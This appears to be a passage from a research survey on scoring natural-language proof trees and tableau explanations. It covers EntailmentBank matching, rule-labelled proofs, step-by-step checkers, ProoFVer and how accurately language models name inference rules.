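Even when the input contains no irrelevant facts, only about a third of the trees match the reference. Scores also fall sharply as the number of steps in the reference increases. With irrelevant facts included, 79.3% of trees match when the reference has one step and 17.9% when it has two. None of the 52 trees with three-step references match.

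Longer arguments are harder, but they can also have more valid alternatives. If each step must combine at least two nodes, there are four ways to arrange three leaves in a tree, 26 to arrange four and 236 to arrange five. Most of these arrangements would make poor arguments, but if even a few are sound, a single reference tree won't cover them all.

### How often matching rejects a valid tree

Dalvi and colleagues knowingly treated one tree as the only correct answer. They considered this reasonable for the two easier versions because so few facts were available that a second valid tree seemed unlikely. But when they checked 50 development-set trees that the program had marked as imperfect, they found that about a quarter were valid, most often because the same facts could be combined in another order or in a different number of steps.

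The smallest example has three facts. The reference uses all of them at once, while the system combines two of them first:

```
Reference:   fact 1 & fact 2 & fact 3  ->  hypothesis

System:      fact 1 & fact 2           ->  new sentence
             new sentence & fact 3     ->  hypothesis
```

Both trees have the same three leaves, so the leaf score is 100%. The reference's only step has three inputs and each of the system's steps has two, so no steps match, the step score is 0%, and the whole tree counts as wrong.

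*METGEN* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example of this kind. The hypothesis is that a full moon is the moon phase that occurs after a waxing gibbous. Two facts state that a full moon and a waxing gibbous are phases of the moon, and a third states that the full moon comes after the waxing gibbous. The system first combined the two facts about phases into one sentence, then added the fact about their order. This is, if anything, easier to follow than combining all the facts in one step.

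To estimate how often this happens, Dalvi and colleagues judged 50 randomly chosen trees from the easiest version by hand and accepted 58%, compared with 35.6% by matching. Matching clearly scores the model too low, but the size of the error is uncertain because the two percentages come from different sets of trees and the sample is small. The 35.6%, later revised to 35.3%, is the score on all 340 test trees, and Dalvi and colleagues do not specify which part of the dataset the 50 trees came from. If they came from the development set, where 42.8% of the model's trees matched, the gap would be about 15 points instead of 22. With a sample of 50, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 71%.

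Hong and colleagues made a better comparison by having both people and the scoring program judge trees for the same 100 test questions. Three students rated the trees from three systems of similar size and agreed well with each other (kappa 0.76). The first two systems in the table are versions of EntailmentWriter, and METGEN is the researchers' own.

| System | Relevant facts only: matching | Relevant facts only: people | With irrelevant facts: matching | With irrelevant facts: people |
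|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, whole tree at once | 35% | 46% | 21% | 26% |
| EntailmentWriter, step by step | 35% | 47% | 25% | 35% |
| METGEN | 36% | 53% | 27% | 39% |

Matching underestimates every system, by between 5 and 17 points. The error is largest for METGEN, so the scores are also unreliable for comparing systems. When the systems are given only the relevant facts, METGEN leads by one point when scored by matching and by at least six when scored by human judgment. A six-point lead on 100 questions could be chance, but METGEN's design also gives reason to expect matching to be unfair to it. METGEN always combines exactly two nodes at a time, while 26% of the test trees contain a step with three or more inputs, so it scores zero on those questions however good its reasoning is.

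### Inner sentences that score too well

The score for inner sentences can err in the opposite direction. Hong and colleagues describe a tree in which the system combined a relevant fact with an irrelevant one, wrote a conclusion that did not follow from them, and then used it to reach the hypothesis. The score for steps was correctly 0, but the score for inner sentences was a perfect 1.

Two features of the official program explain this. It counts the hypothesis as an inner sentence, although the system receives the hypothesis in the question and only has to repeat it. It also lets several of the system's sentences match the same reference sentence without penalty. Here, it matched both the faulty conclusion and the hypothesis at the root to the reference's hypothesis. The faulty conclusion was similar enough in wording to pass the BLEURT threshold, and the root was identical.

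A system can therefore gain credit by writing something close to the hypothesis as an intermediate conclusion, whether or not the facts support it. Yang and colleagues report that models tend to invent conclusions in this way. In one of their examples, the hypothesis is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. EntailmentWriter concluded that it would occur 28 days after June 2, although neither of the facts it combined mentioned June.

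The overall results fit this explanation. When EntailmentWriter has to search the full collection, its F-score is 35.9 for inner sentences but only 7.4 for steps. It seems unlikely that a system would draw so many correct conclusions while so rarely choosing the right inputs.

Hong and colleagues also found a bug in the official program. It counted a tree's inner sentences as entirely correct whenever every sentence the system wrote was acceptable, even if others were missing. For the easiest version of the task, the share of trees with perfect inner sentences dropped from 52.9% in the original paper to 38.5% in the revised one. The whole-tree score hardly changed, because a tree with a missing sentence usually fails on its steps as well.

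### Later results on the same trees

Matching scores on EntailmentBank rose slowly at first. Given only the relevant facts, the best version of METGEN matched 37.0% of the test trees, and Yang and colleagues' system matched 38.9%. With irrelevant facts added, the scores fell to 28.0% and 33.3%. Yang and colleagues warn that the scores ignore alternative valid trees and may exaggerate the difficulty of long proofs. They consider the score for leaves the most trustworthy, since different valid trees often use the same facts. Their system improved much more over EntailmentWriter by that score, choosing exactly the right facts for 58.8% of the questions, compared with 48.8% for EntailmentWriter.

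In *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, Gupta (2026) tested language models on producing EntailmentBank trees, some with only instructions and examples in a prompt and others after further training for the task. A model with further training scored best on several measures of structure and meaning. Yang and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2022, when their own small trained system did much better than GPT-3 and Codex, two large models that they only prompted.

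These comparisons may overstate the benefit of training. A model trained on EntailmentBank learns how many facts its annotators tended to combine in one step and how they worded their conclusions, and matching rewards both habits. A prompted model has to pick up these habits from a few examples, if it can at all, and loses points for valid trees in another style. Only human ratings of both kinds of trees could show how much of the trained model's advantage comes from better reasoning and how much from imitating the annotators more closely.

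Some recent work uses the datasets without scoring whole trees. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) splits the EntailmentBank trees into single steps and treats each as a separate entailment problem. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses sentences from RuleTaker and ProofWriter to test translations into logic.

### What this means for tableaux

Dalvi and colleagues found that when EntailmentBank's matching rejects a valid tree, the most common reason is the tree's structure. Abzianidze considers the matching too strict because it penalises paraphrases of the inner sentences, but this is only a small part of the problem, since the BLEURT threshold already accepts most paraphrases. Character offsets would remove the variation in wording, so a program could compare tableau entries exactly, without a learned metric that accepts one bad match in five.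 But two valid tableaux for the same pair of sentences could still differ in structure and fail to match.

This problem is less serious when all the reference proofs come from LangPro than in EntailmentBank, where the trees reflect the choices of several annotators. A system can learn a single prover's conventions in training, but its whole-tree score would then measure both sound reasoning and familiarity with those conventions. A system that reasoned just as well but had never trained on the proof bank could score far lower.

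A program could remove some of the differences before comparing two trees. If the same entry appears in both branches and depends only on entries above the split, the program can move it up and keep one copy. This would make the two versions of the Alzheimer's proof identical. The builders of the proof bank could also run the prover several times with its rules in different orders, store each distinct proof, and give credit for the best match, as RuleTaker does.

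Neither measure would produce a complete list of valid proofs. RuleTaker has complete lists because its problems are tiny and state all their rules, while a tableau for ordinary sentences can draw on about 80 rules and a large store of lexical relations. A proof that matches a correct reference would still be valid, but one that doesn't match could be either wrong or valid but different, and deciding which would require checking its individual steps.

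## Scoring a proof tree with rule labels

When each step in a proof names its rule, a program can compare the rule names too. Abzianidze proposes two formats that include them. One adds a plain list of rules to the lexical relations, and the other is a complete proof tree with every step labeled by its rule.

### A multiset of rules

The list of rules is a *multiset*, so repeats count but order does not. For the contradiction between "Many birds hover high" and "Few birds fly", the list contains the monotonicity rule and the rule that removes the modifier "high". It omits the rules that close the two branches, because the lexical relations hover ⊑ fly and many | few already contain that information.

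The format helps most with pairs that need no lexical relation and would otherwise have an empty explanation. The proof that "Not all birds fly" entails "Some bird does not fly" uses four rules:

- negation, for "not" in the premise
- "all" marked false
- "some" marked false
- negation, for "does not" in the hypothesis

Suppose a system returns this list but includes the negation rule only once. All three of its rules are correct, so precision is 1. It found three of the four reference rules, so recall is 0.75 and the F-score is 0.86. If repeats did not count, the system would get a perfect score despite the omission.

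Abzianidze wants rule names to match exactly, because looser matching would inflate the score. For example, the proof of the reverse inference, from "Some bird does not fly" to "Not all birds fly", uses two negation rules plus the rules for "some" and "all", both marked true. These signs matter because they change what a rule does. If "all birds fly" is marked false, the proof can introduce a new bird that does not fly, but if it is marked true, the proof can only apply it to things it has already introduced. Under exact matching, the list for one direction scores 0.5 against the reference for the other, whereas it would score 1 if the program ignored the signs.

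Even an exact match is fairly weak evidence of reasoning. The two sentences contain the words "not", "all", "some" and "does not", so a system could guess most of the list from those words and would only have to work out the signs. It would not have to show which statements each rule applies to or how the results combine into a contradiction.

### Matching whole steps

In *labelled tree matching*, a step counts only if its inputs, its output and its rule name all agree with the reference. Abzianidze's complete proofs include the rules that close branches but leave out those that only rearrange words. The birds proof then has four steps:

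| Inputs | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | Entries 3 to 6, in two branches | monotonicity |
| Entry 3, "c hovers high" | Entry 7, "c hovers" | modifier |
| Entries 4 and 7 | Left branch closes | subsumption |
| Entries 5 and 6 | Right branch closes | exclusion |

Suppose a system builds this tree correctly but labels entry 7 with a rule for "and", as if "hovers high" meant "hovers and is high". All four steps match if the scoring ignores labels, giving a step F-score of 1, but only three match if it compares them, so precision, recall and F-score are all 0.75.

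The two scores are easy to compare because they differ only in the number of matching steps:

- F-score = 2 × matching steps / (steps in the system's tree + steps in the reference)

Dividing the labelled score by the unlabelled score gives the share of correctly built steps that also have the right rule label. That share is three quarters in this example, and also for a system that scores 0.8 without labels and 0.6 with them.

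Comparing the scores with and without rule labels helps diagnose errors. If a system scores 0.75 both ways, it has built a wrong step, and its tree may not prove anything. If it scores 1 without labels and 0.75 with them, its proof is complete but one rule name is wrong. The system may only need to learn the names, or it may be producing familiar-looking entries without having learned what justifies them. The gap between the scores does not distinguish these explanations.

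A small gap can also mean little, because the entries often reveal the rule's name. If one entry is that "c does not fly" is false and the next is that "c flies" is true, the rule is obviously negation. Rule names add the most information when several kinds of reasoning could connect the same sentences.

### A right conclusion without a stated rule

Abzianidze gives an example of this from RuleTaker, the dataset whose proofs consist of numbered facts and rules:

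```
Fact:         The cat likes the rabbit.
Rule:         If an animal likes the bald eagle,
              then it does not like the rabbit.
Conclusion:   The cat does not like the bald eagle.
```

A RuleTaker proof only has to connect the fact to the rule. A system that does this gets full marks even though the proof does not show how the conclusion follows from the two sentences. Abzianidze objects that the system may have applied the rule by accident.

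The valid inference is *modus tollens*: if the "then" part of a rule is false, the "if" part must be false too. A system could reach the same conclusion through a faulty shortcut, such as concluding that the "if" part is false whenever a fact mentions the same animal as the "then" part. But given that the cat does *not* like the rabbit, the system would still conclude that the cat does not like the bald eagle, which does not follow.

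If the system must name the rule it uses, a program can test whether that rule fits the sentences. Abzianidze considers this especially worthwhile for modus tollens because people are known to find it difficult. However, the system generates the name along with the rest of the proof, so a system with the bad habit could learn to write "modus tollens" whenever it denies the "if" part of a rule.

### Several correct names for one inference

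Modus tollens is one of several ways to prove the conclusion about the cat. Another proof takes the contrapositive of the "if" sentence, "If an animal likes the rabbit, then it does not like the bald eagle", and applies it to the cat. A tableau proof starts from the assumption that the cat does like the bald eagle and splits the original "if" sentence into two branches, both of which end in a contradiction. All three proofs are valid, but their steps and rule names differ, so if one were used as the reference, the other two would score badly.

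Rule labels tie the score to one proof system. LangPro, for example, has a rule that only compensates for parser mistakes. A system that interpreted the sentences correctly would not need that rule, but would lose a mark for omitting it.

A system may also do badly only because it lacks the list of available rules. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (2026) reports that, on proofs about ontologies (formal collections of definitions), adding the inference rules to the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's scores roughly two- to threefold. The rules made much less difference to o4-mini, probably because it had already learned them in training. These scores measure whether the steps are correct, not whether they are labelled with the right rules, but lacking the rule list should harm labelling even more.

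Rules can also overlap. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, reproduce a human proof in which a monitor called LG34 is in the lab, every monitor in the lab is cheaper than its original price, and so LG34 is cheaper than its original price. The annotator called this step *universal instantiation*, which means applying a general statement to an individual. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, give a step of the same form: Alonzo has compassion, anyone who has compassion can provide care, so Alonzo provides care. Their program accepts the name *implication elimination*, which means using an "if" sentence whose "if" part is true. Both names are reasonable because a step of this form does both.

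The simplest remedy is a convention for naming steps that combine two operations, such as the one in the prompt that Zhang and colleagues use. For example, if a step uses an "if" sentence to reach "A or B" and then rules out A to reach B, the model must name the step after the rule for "or". Such conventions make labels comparable, but they also make part of the score depend on how well a system follows instructions.

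How finely a rule system divides its rules also matters. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), language models wrote proofs in a small formal language explained in the prompt. Its left-and rule derives the left half of an "and" statement, and its right-and rule derives the right half. A version of DeepSeek-R1 derived C from "A and C" but named left-and instead of right-and. GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake on a very simple problem, confusing the two rules for "if and only if". Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models have learned what such rules are for but not exactly how they work.

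Whether DeepSeek-R1 made a mistake with "A and C" depends on the list of rules. Zhang and colleagues have a single rule for taking either half of an "and" statement, so its step would be correct under their system. Arkoudas and Batzoglou can reasonably reply that the prompt defined separate rules for the left and right halves, and that a formal proof has to be precise. But the distinction adds nothing when grading explanations, since anyone can see from the output which half the step kept.

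The same reasoning applies to the signs in LangPro's rule names. A multiset needs them in the names because it doesn't record them anywhere else. The entries in a tree already show whether "all birds fly" is true or false, so a program could use the broader name "all" without losing information. A dataset of labelled trees could therefore use fewer, broader names than a dataset of multisets.

### How often people choose the right name

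The proof about LG34 comes from *P-FOLIO*, the main collection of human proofs with rule names. Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) had six students with a background in formal logic write its 1,430 proofs for short reasoning problems. For each step, the students gave the one or two premises used, the conclusion and the name of one of about 30 rules. They could not use proof by contradiction or by cases, so a tableau, which relies on both, cannot match these references.

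The annotators worked in pairs and corrected each other's proofs, but they sometimes found it hard to name the rule behind a step. Yu and colleagues report that annotators could mistake universal instantiation for *hypothetical syllogism*, which joins two general statements into a third. A label in their published example is also doubtful. From "All skyscrapers are in urban areas", the annotator concluded that something outside an urban area is not a skyscraper, and called this modus tollens. Modus tollens would need a second premise about a particular building. Turning one general statement into another in this way is *transposition*, which is a separate rule on the list.

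A rule name can also fit what the annotator was trying to do even though the step is invalid. In one problem that Ansari and Liza examine, a premise denies that a Harry Styles song is both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that the song is neither, and called the step "De Morgan's". De Morgan's law applies to the denial of an "and" statement, but it only allows the conclusion that at least one of the two parts is false. Labelled matching would give a system full marks for copying this step and none for applying the law correctly. Ansari and Liza checked whether the conclusions in P-FOLIO follow from the premises cited for them, but did not check the rule names, so the names' error rate is unknown.

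### How often language models choose the right name

Yu and colleagues tested an early-2024 version of GPT-4 on single steps from the human proofs. One task was to name the rule, and the other was to judge whether the conclusion was true given the premises.

| Rules used in the step | Rule named correctly | Conclusion judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known rules | 55% | 85–87% |
| Complex rules | 41–44% | 71–80% |

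The ranges cover two versions of each prompt. The figures suggest that GPT-4 could often recognise a valid step without being able to name its rule, though the gap of about 30 points is probably larger than the real difference between the two abilities. In the second task, which tested recognition, the right answer was always "true", so a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100%. Naming a rule meant choosing from a long list, and the annotators' own choices were sometimes debatable.

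Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence, because their program tested the model's own steps without human labels. They used ProverQA, a set of logic problems with premises in both English and logical notation. Models had to give the inputs, conclusion and rule name for each step. The program first tested whether the conclusion followed from the inputs and then whether the step fitted the named rule. The table compares models before and after training that rewarded steps for passing these tests.

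| Model | Conclusion follows: before | Conclusion follows: after | Fits named rule: before | Fits named rule: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1% | 54.7% | 9.2% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 70.2% | 18.9% | 41.2% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 82.6% | 95.0% | 52.5% | 87.3% |

The gaps make wrong rule names look more common than they are, because a step passes the rule test only if every earlier step it relies on has also passed. If a model names the wrong rule for the first of three steps and each later step depends on the one before, all three fail, even though every conclusion follows and the other two names are right.

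Still, the results for Qwen2.5-7B show that a model can get better at naming rules with little change in how often its conclusions follow. Training raised the share of steps that fit their named rule by 22 points, but raised the share of conclusions that follow by less than 3. When Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded the same model only for correct answers in the required format, conclusions followed about as often as before (68.1%), but only 12.5% of steps fit their named rule. A low labelled score is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning if the model wasn't trained on rule names. With a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, the full training nearly closed the gap between the two shares, with 96.6% of conclusions following and 94.4% of steps fitting their named rule.

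Accuracy also varies greatly from rule to rule. *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on symbolic logic problems, some from software that teaches students to write proofs, and used that software's checker to test the steps. DeepSeek-V3 got 99.2% of steps right when they only swapped the two sides of an "or" statement, but 64.1% when they turned an "if" statement around. GPT-4o got 89.3% and 45.8%. These figures do not separate wrong rule names from wrong conclusions, but they show how much an average depends on the mix of rules in a test. If most proofs in a dataset use a few easy rules, a high labelled score can hide repeated failures on the rare ones, so the results should also include a score for each rule.

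A system may not need training on every rule it has to name. Zhang and colleagues tested the ProverQA-trained Qwen3-8B on 51 human-written problems, using a prompt that defined seven additional kinds of rule. The model's steps fitted the named rule 63.1% of the time for the new kinds and 58.9% for the familiar ones. The test is small, but it suggests that a prompt defining LangPro's rules would let systems attempt labelled proofs without first training on thousands of them.

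## Checking a proof step by step without a reference proof

A program can grade a proof without a reference if it can test whether each step follows from the entries it uses. A valid proof then passes even if nobody has stored it. Abzianidze designed labelled proofs for comparison with a reference, but they also contain what such a checker needs: the words and sign of each entry, the entries it came from and the rule that produced it. Checking is also much easier than proving. LangPro has to search for a proof, and by default it gives up after 400 rule applications, while a checker only has to test the steps it receives, such as the four in the birds proof.

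### The procedure

A checker for labelled tableaux receives the two sentences, the proposed label and the proof. It then has five tasks:

1. Confirm that the starting entries have the right signs for the proposed label.
2. Confirm that each span exists. Its offsets must lie within the sentence and mark whole words.
3. Test each step against the rule it names.
4. Confirm that every branch ends in two entries that cannot both hold.
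5. List the lexical relations that the proof relies on.

The third task takes the most work. A rule in LangPro consists of a pattern for the entries it uses, a pattern for the entries it adds, and a list of conditions. For example, if no A is B, then anything already named on the branch is either not an A or not a B. The checker has to confirm that the input has the form "no A is B", that the name already occurs on the branch, and that the proof includes both new branches. A proof that left one out would leave a possible counterexample unchecked.

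The rule for "some" requires the opposite, that the name be new. Suppose the two sentences are "A dog is running" and "A dog is sleeping". If a proof used c for both dogs, it could derive that c is running and sleeping, and close the branch. The checker should reject the second use of c because the sentences may be about different dogs.

Each step must also use only entries that lie above it on the same branch. The broken birds tree from the discussion of unlabelled proofs had a perfect score for its nodes, but it fails the third task because no rule derives "c hovers" from "many birds fly".

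### A valid proof in a different order

The reference proof for the birds splits into two branches and then removes "high" in the left one. Another system might remove "high" first:

```
1  Many birds hover high.    T   premise
2  Few birds fly.            T   hypothesis
3  Many birds hover.         T   from 1, modifier
 |
 |-- 4  c hovers.            T   from 2 and 3, monotonicity
 |   5  c flies.             F   from 2 and 3, monotonicity
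 |      closed by 4 and 5, because hover ⊑ fly
 |
 |-- 6  Many birds fly.      T   from 2 and 3, monotonicity
     7  Few birds fly.       T   from 2 and 3, monotonicity
        closed by 6 and 7, because many | few
```

Only the two steps that close the branches match the reference, so the labelled step F-score is 0.5. The checker still accepts the whole proof as valid. Both sentences start with T, and every span exists. Entry 3 follows because whatever hovers high hovers, and "many" is upward monotone in its verb phrase. The monotonicity step has both of its branches, and each branch closes. The checker lists the same relations that the reference uses, hover ⊑ fly and many | few.

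This result depends on the list of rules. Step 3 needs a modifier rule that works inside a sentence about many birds. If the checker had that rule only for named things such as c, it would reject a sound step. Checking therefore has a milder form of the problem with alternative proofs, because someone can add the missing rule once and every proof that uses it will pass. The checker could also give the unfamiliar step to LangPro as a small entailment problem.

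### A valid form with a false relation

Now suppose a system closes the left branch by assuming that "hover" excludes "high":

```
1  Many birds hover high.    T   premise
2  Few birds fly.            T   hypothesis
 |
 |-- 3  c hovers high.       T   from 1 and 2, monotonicity
 |   4  c flies.             F   from 1 and 2, monotonicity
 |   5  c hovers.            T   from 3, conjunction
 |   6  c is high.           T   from 3, conjunction
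 |      closed by 5 and 6, because hover | high
 |
 |-- 7  Many birds fly.      T   from 1 and 2, monotonicity
     8  Few birds fly.       T   from 1 and 2, monotonicity
        closed by 7 and 8, because many | few
```

If the checker has a rule that splits "hovers high" into "hovers" and "is high", this proof passes the first four tasks, and the label it proves is correct. But the relation hover | high is false, since a bird that hovers high is both hovering and high. The checker can conclude only that, if hover | high and many | few are true, the sentences contradict each other.

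A system can pass a check that tests only a proof's form by assuming whatever relation the proof needs. Abzianidze does this deliberately when LangPro learns relations from failed proofs, and only about a quarter of those relations were correct. A language model that has guessed the label could also work backwards to relations that support it, and such a check would accept the proof.

A program can catch some false relations by testing whether each sentence alone contradicts itself. If hovering excludes being high, "Many birds hover high" contradicts itself, and a tableau could prove that it entails or contradicts anything. Ordinary captions rarely contradict themselves, so such a contradiction is a good reason to reject the relation. But most false relations don't produce one. The learned relation star ⊑ sky, for example, doesn't make a sentence about stars contradict itself.

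Checking the remaining relations requires a dictionary, a person or a model. A checker that accepts only relations in WordNet would presumably reject hover | high, but it would also reject true relations that are missing from WordNet. It could still accept a relation that holds only for an unusual sense of a word. LangPro has a setting that reduces this risk by considering only the most frequent senses.

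A person or a language model can judge relations that no dictionary lists. Whether something can hover and be high at the same time, for example, is a much narrower question than whether an explanation is good. The judge should still see the two sentences, because some relations, such as slow down ⊑ treat, hold only in certain contexts.

### The parse and the rules

The checker depends on the parse as well as the lexical relations, because the proof rules apply to grammatical structure even when the proof displays ordinary words. To remove "high", for instance, the checker needs a parse in which it modifies "hover". If the checker uses the same parser as LangPro, both programs can make the same mistake, and the checker will accept a proof based on that mistake. LangPro can run with either of two parsers, and Abzianidze found that combining their results raised accuracy on unseen SICK pairs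 by about 1%. The parsers therefore make partly different mistakes, so a checker could test each proof with both and flag those that pass with only one.

The rules can be wrong too. About 25 of LangPro's roughly 80 rules are shortcuts that combine several other rules. A checker could expand each shortcut into its separate steps, which would leave about 55 rules for people to verify. Optional settings also need checking. One of them makes LangPro conclude from "baby kangaroo" that something is both a baby and a kangaroo. With the same setting, LangPro would conclude that a toy kangaroo is a kangaroo unless someone had listed "toy" as an exception.

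Small omissions in a rule can matter a great deal. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that the published rules of FLD, a benchmark of computer-generated proofs, omit the requirement that a name introduced for "some" be new. They also warn that many such benchmarks rely on proof software written from scratch, with no guarantee that it is correct. They built the checker for their own benchmark on Athena, an existing proof system.

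Some rules reflect a convention about how to read the sentences. SNLI's annotators assumed that both captions described the same scene, so they would probably call "A dog is running" and "A dog is sleeping" a contradiction. A strict checker rejects a proof of this that uses the same constant, c, for both dogs. With LangPro's option to treat "a dog" as "the dog", the proof is acceptable. The checker has to use the reading that the labels assume, or it will reject good explanations of those labels.

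### ProoFVer

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) presents a working system in which a program computes the label from a structured proof. The task is fact verification, which closely resembles NLI, with evidence from Wikipedia as the premise and a claim as the hypothesis. The label is whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't give enough information.

A neural network works through the claim from left to right. It copies a span from the claim, copies a span from the evidence, and chooses one of six relations between them from MacCartney and Manning's scheme of seven. The software restricts what the network can write at each point, so it can only use spans that appear in the text. The network can also mark part of the claim as having no counterpart in the evidence.

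An automaton, a simple program that moves between a few states according to fixed rules, then computes the verdict from the relations alone. Spans with the same meaning leave the state unchanged. An exclusion turns "supported" into "refuted", and so does a negation, but a second negation turns it back. These examples show how the relations determine the verdict:

| Claim | Relations, in order | Verdict |
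|---|---|---|
| Southampton F.C. is a soccer team | same meaning, claim follows from evidence | supported |
| A certain novel is a short story | same meaning, exclusion, same meaning | refuted |
| Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors annually | same meaning, unrelated, same meaning, same meaning | not enough information |
| Psych is neither a drama nor comedy | same meaning, negation, negation | supported (wrong) |

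In the third example, the evidence mentions attracting visitors, not feeding them. In the last example, the evidence describes Psych as a comedy drama. The network treated "neither" and "nor" as separate negations, and the automaton cancelled one against the other. Each relation is understandable on its own, but their combination is wrong.

Krishna and colleagues generated the network's training proofs automatically. They aligned claims with evidence, looked up relations in WordNet and other resources, and discarded sequences that led the automaton to the wrong verdict. For 93.59% of the claims, this left two candidate proofs. The trained system labelled 58.29% of the development claims correctly when they chose between the candidates arbitrarily, and 80.23% when they also used records of how annotators had altered Wikipedia sentences to create the claims. Since every candidate led to the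 right verdict, the 22-point gap shows that a correct verdict is weak evidence that the relations behind it are correct.

ProoFVer reached 79.25% accuracy on the test set of FEVER, the main dataset for this task. The better of two neural classifiers that received evidence from the same search component reached 75.96%. With a newer search component, ProoFVer reached 79.47%, the highest accuracy on the public leaderboard at the time, but a classifier using that component was only 0.3 points behind. Adding superfluous evidence changed ProoFVer's "supported" or "refuted" verdict for about 6% of claims, compared with 9–12% for the classifiers.

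ProoFVer's advantage was much larger on Symmetric FEVER, a test set designed to expose systems that guess from the claim alone. It scored 81.70%, compared with 68.49% for the better classifier. After further training on similar examples, their scores were almost equal, at 85.88% and 85.45%, but that training lowered both classifiers' scores on ordinary FEVER by more than nine points and ProoFVer's by less than three.

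Krishna and colleagues also tested whether the proofs help people predict the system's decisions. Fifteen researchers and doctoral students, none of whom knew natural logic, judged 60 claims. For each claim, some saw the proof, with its relations put into plain English, and the evidence sentences it used. Others saw all five retrieved evidence sentences and no proof.

| ProoFVer's decision | Predicted correctly with the proof | Predicted correctly with evidence only |
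|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 86.67% | 70% |
| Supported | 91.67% | 73.33% |
| Not enough information | 66.67% | 65% |
| All | 81.67% | 69.44% |

The proofs helped considerably when the system reached a definite verdict, but hardly at all when it found too little evidence and readers often filled the gap with their own knowledge. Part of the benefit may come from having fewer sentences to read, since the proof also picks out the relevant evidence. The wording of the relations also helps, because a reader who learns that the evidence "contradicts the claim span" almost knows the verdict already. Because the study measures how well people can predict ProoFVer's verdicts, a clear proof of a wrong verdict would count as a success.

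The automaton guarantees that the verdict follows from the relations under its rules, but a network still chooses the relations. For the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" is "mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh", the network chose relations that support the claim, and it chose the same ones when the researchers deleted "mistakenly". Another claim was that North Vietnam existed only from 1934 to 1940. The evidence gives 1945 to 1976, but the proof compared the start and end years separately instead of comparing the two periods. Each comparison produced an exclusion, and the two exclusions led the automaton to "not enough information" instead of the correct verdict, "refuted".

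*MorphNLI* (Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) relies more on models. A language model edits the premise in small steps until it becomes the hypothesis, and a neural NLI model labels each change. The overall label is the first one that isn't entailment, or entailment if every change is labelled that way. The researchers also tried the natural-logic automaton, but this simpler rule worked better.

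The rule is safe for entailment, because a chain of entailments is an entailment, but it can fail for contradiction. "The dog is running" contradicts "The dog is sleeping", which entails "The dog is alive". If the edits went through these three sentences in order, the rule would wrongly label the first and last a contradiction. In Negru and colleagues' tests, the method helped mainly with unfamiliar data. It raised one model's accuracy on MultiNLI from 53.0% to 58.3% when the model had trained on SICK, but lowered it from 89.9% to 85.0% when the model had trained on MultiNLI.

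### Grading the steps of language-model proofs

*PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic engine to grade proofs that language models write in a fixed format. Each problem uses ordinary English to describe relations between invented terms, such as one being a type of another, and includes two irrelevant statements. The model must reach the answer in two steps, giving the premises, conclusion and rule for each step. The logic allows uncertain conclusions, including inductive ones, so the model must also state how often the conclusion holds and how much evidence supports it.

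The engine works out every conclusion its rules allow from the model's premises and compares the model's conclusion with the closest one. A separate grade measures whether the conclusion of step one reappears as a premise in step two. Neither grade requires a reference proof. When the correct answer is available, a further grade compares it with the model's final conclusion.

An invalid step can still get a high grade because the engine gives partial credit. The two numbers are worth 25 points each, while the subject, the predicate, the type of relation, the supporting evidence and the rule name are worth 5 each. A conclusion about the wrong subject can therefore get 70 of 75 points, or 93%. Partial credit is useful for training a model, but a checker that decides whether a proof is valid should reject that step.

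Li and colleagues tested small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 100 problems. Even when they combined the best steps from three models, many settings produced answers that met fairly loose thresholds for acceptability on fewer than 20% of the problems. These results are weak evidence about larger models. More generally, the engine cannot trace a premise back to the problem, so a model can invent a premise and reason from it correctly. Li and colleagues have the user accept or reject each premise. In a tableau, the checks on starting entries and character offsets would catch an invented premise automatically.

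Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared a strict rule-based checker with a more tolerant one on 400 problems in propositional logic. The tolerant checker repairs missing brackets, ignores the order of the parts of an "and" statement, and lets a proof confuse two closely related rule names. It still rejects any conclusion that does not follow. The repairs raised a model's score by 19 percentage points on average. They also gave the models 300 proofs to check, half of them correct, and used the rule-based checker to grade their verdicts. Language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o from the table, had written most of these proofs.

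| Model | Proofs accepted by strict checker | Proofs accepted with repairs | Right verdict on the 300 proofs | Right verdict and first error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 21% | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 51% | 23% |

Most of the strict checker's rejections for Gemini 2.5 Pro were due to errors in form. A tableau checker should therefore report a wrong rule name separately from a conclusion that doesn't follow.

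The best models are good checkers of these short proofs, but weaker ones can be badly biased. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, while Llama-3.1-405B accepted 84% of them. With judges like these, a system's score could depend more on the choice of judge than on the quality of its proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write a faulty step that they reject when they see it on its own. Asking a model about one step at a time may therefore catch errors that it makes while writing a whole proof.

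In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each step was valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, and atomic, meaning that it applies only one rule. A step counted as relevant if a later step used its conclusion, which can be checked without judging meaning. The table gives the share of solutions in which every step passed.

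| Model | All valid | All relevant | All atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples in the prompt | 7.6% | 56.2% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with examples in the prompt | 13.1% | 33.8% | 5.7% |
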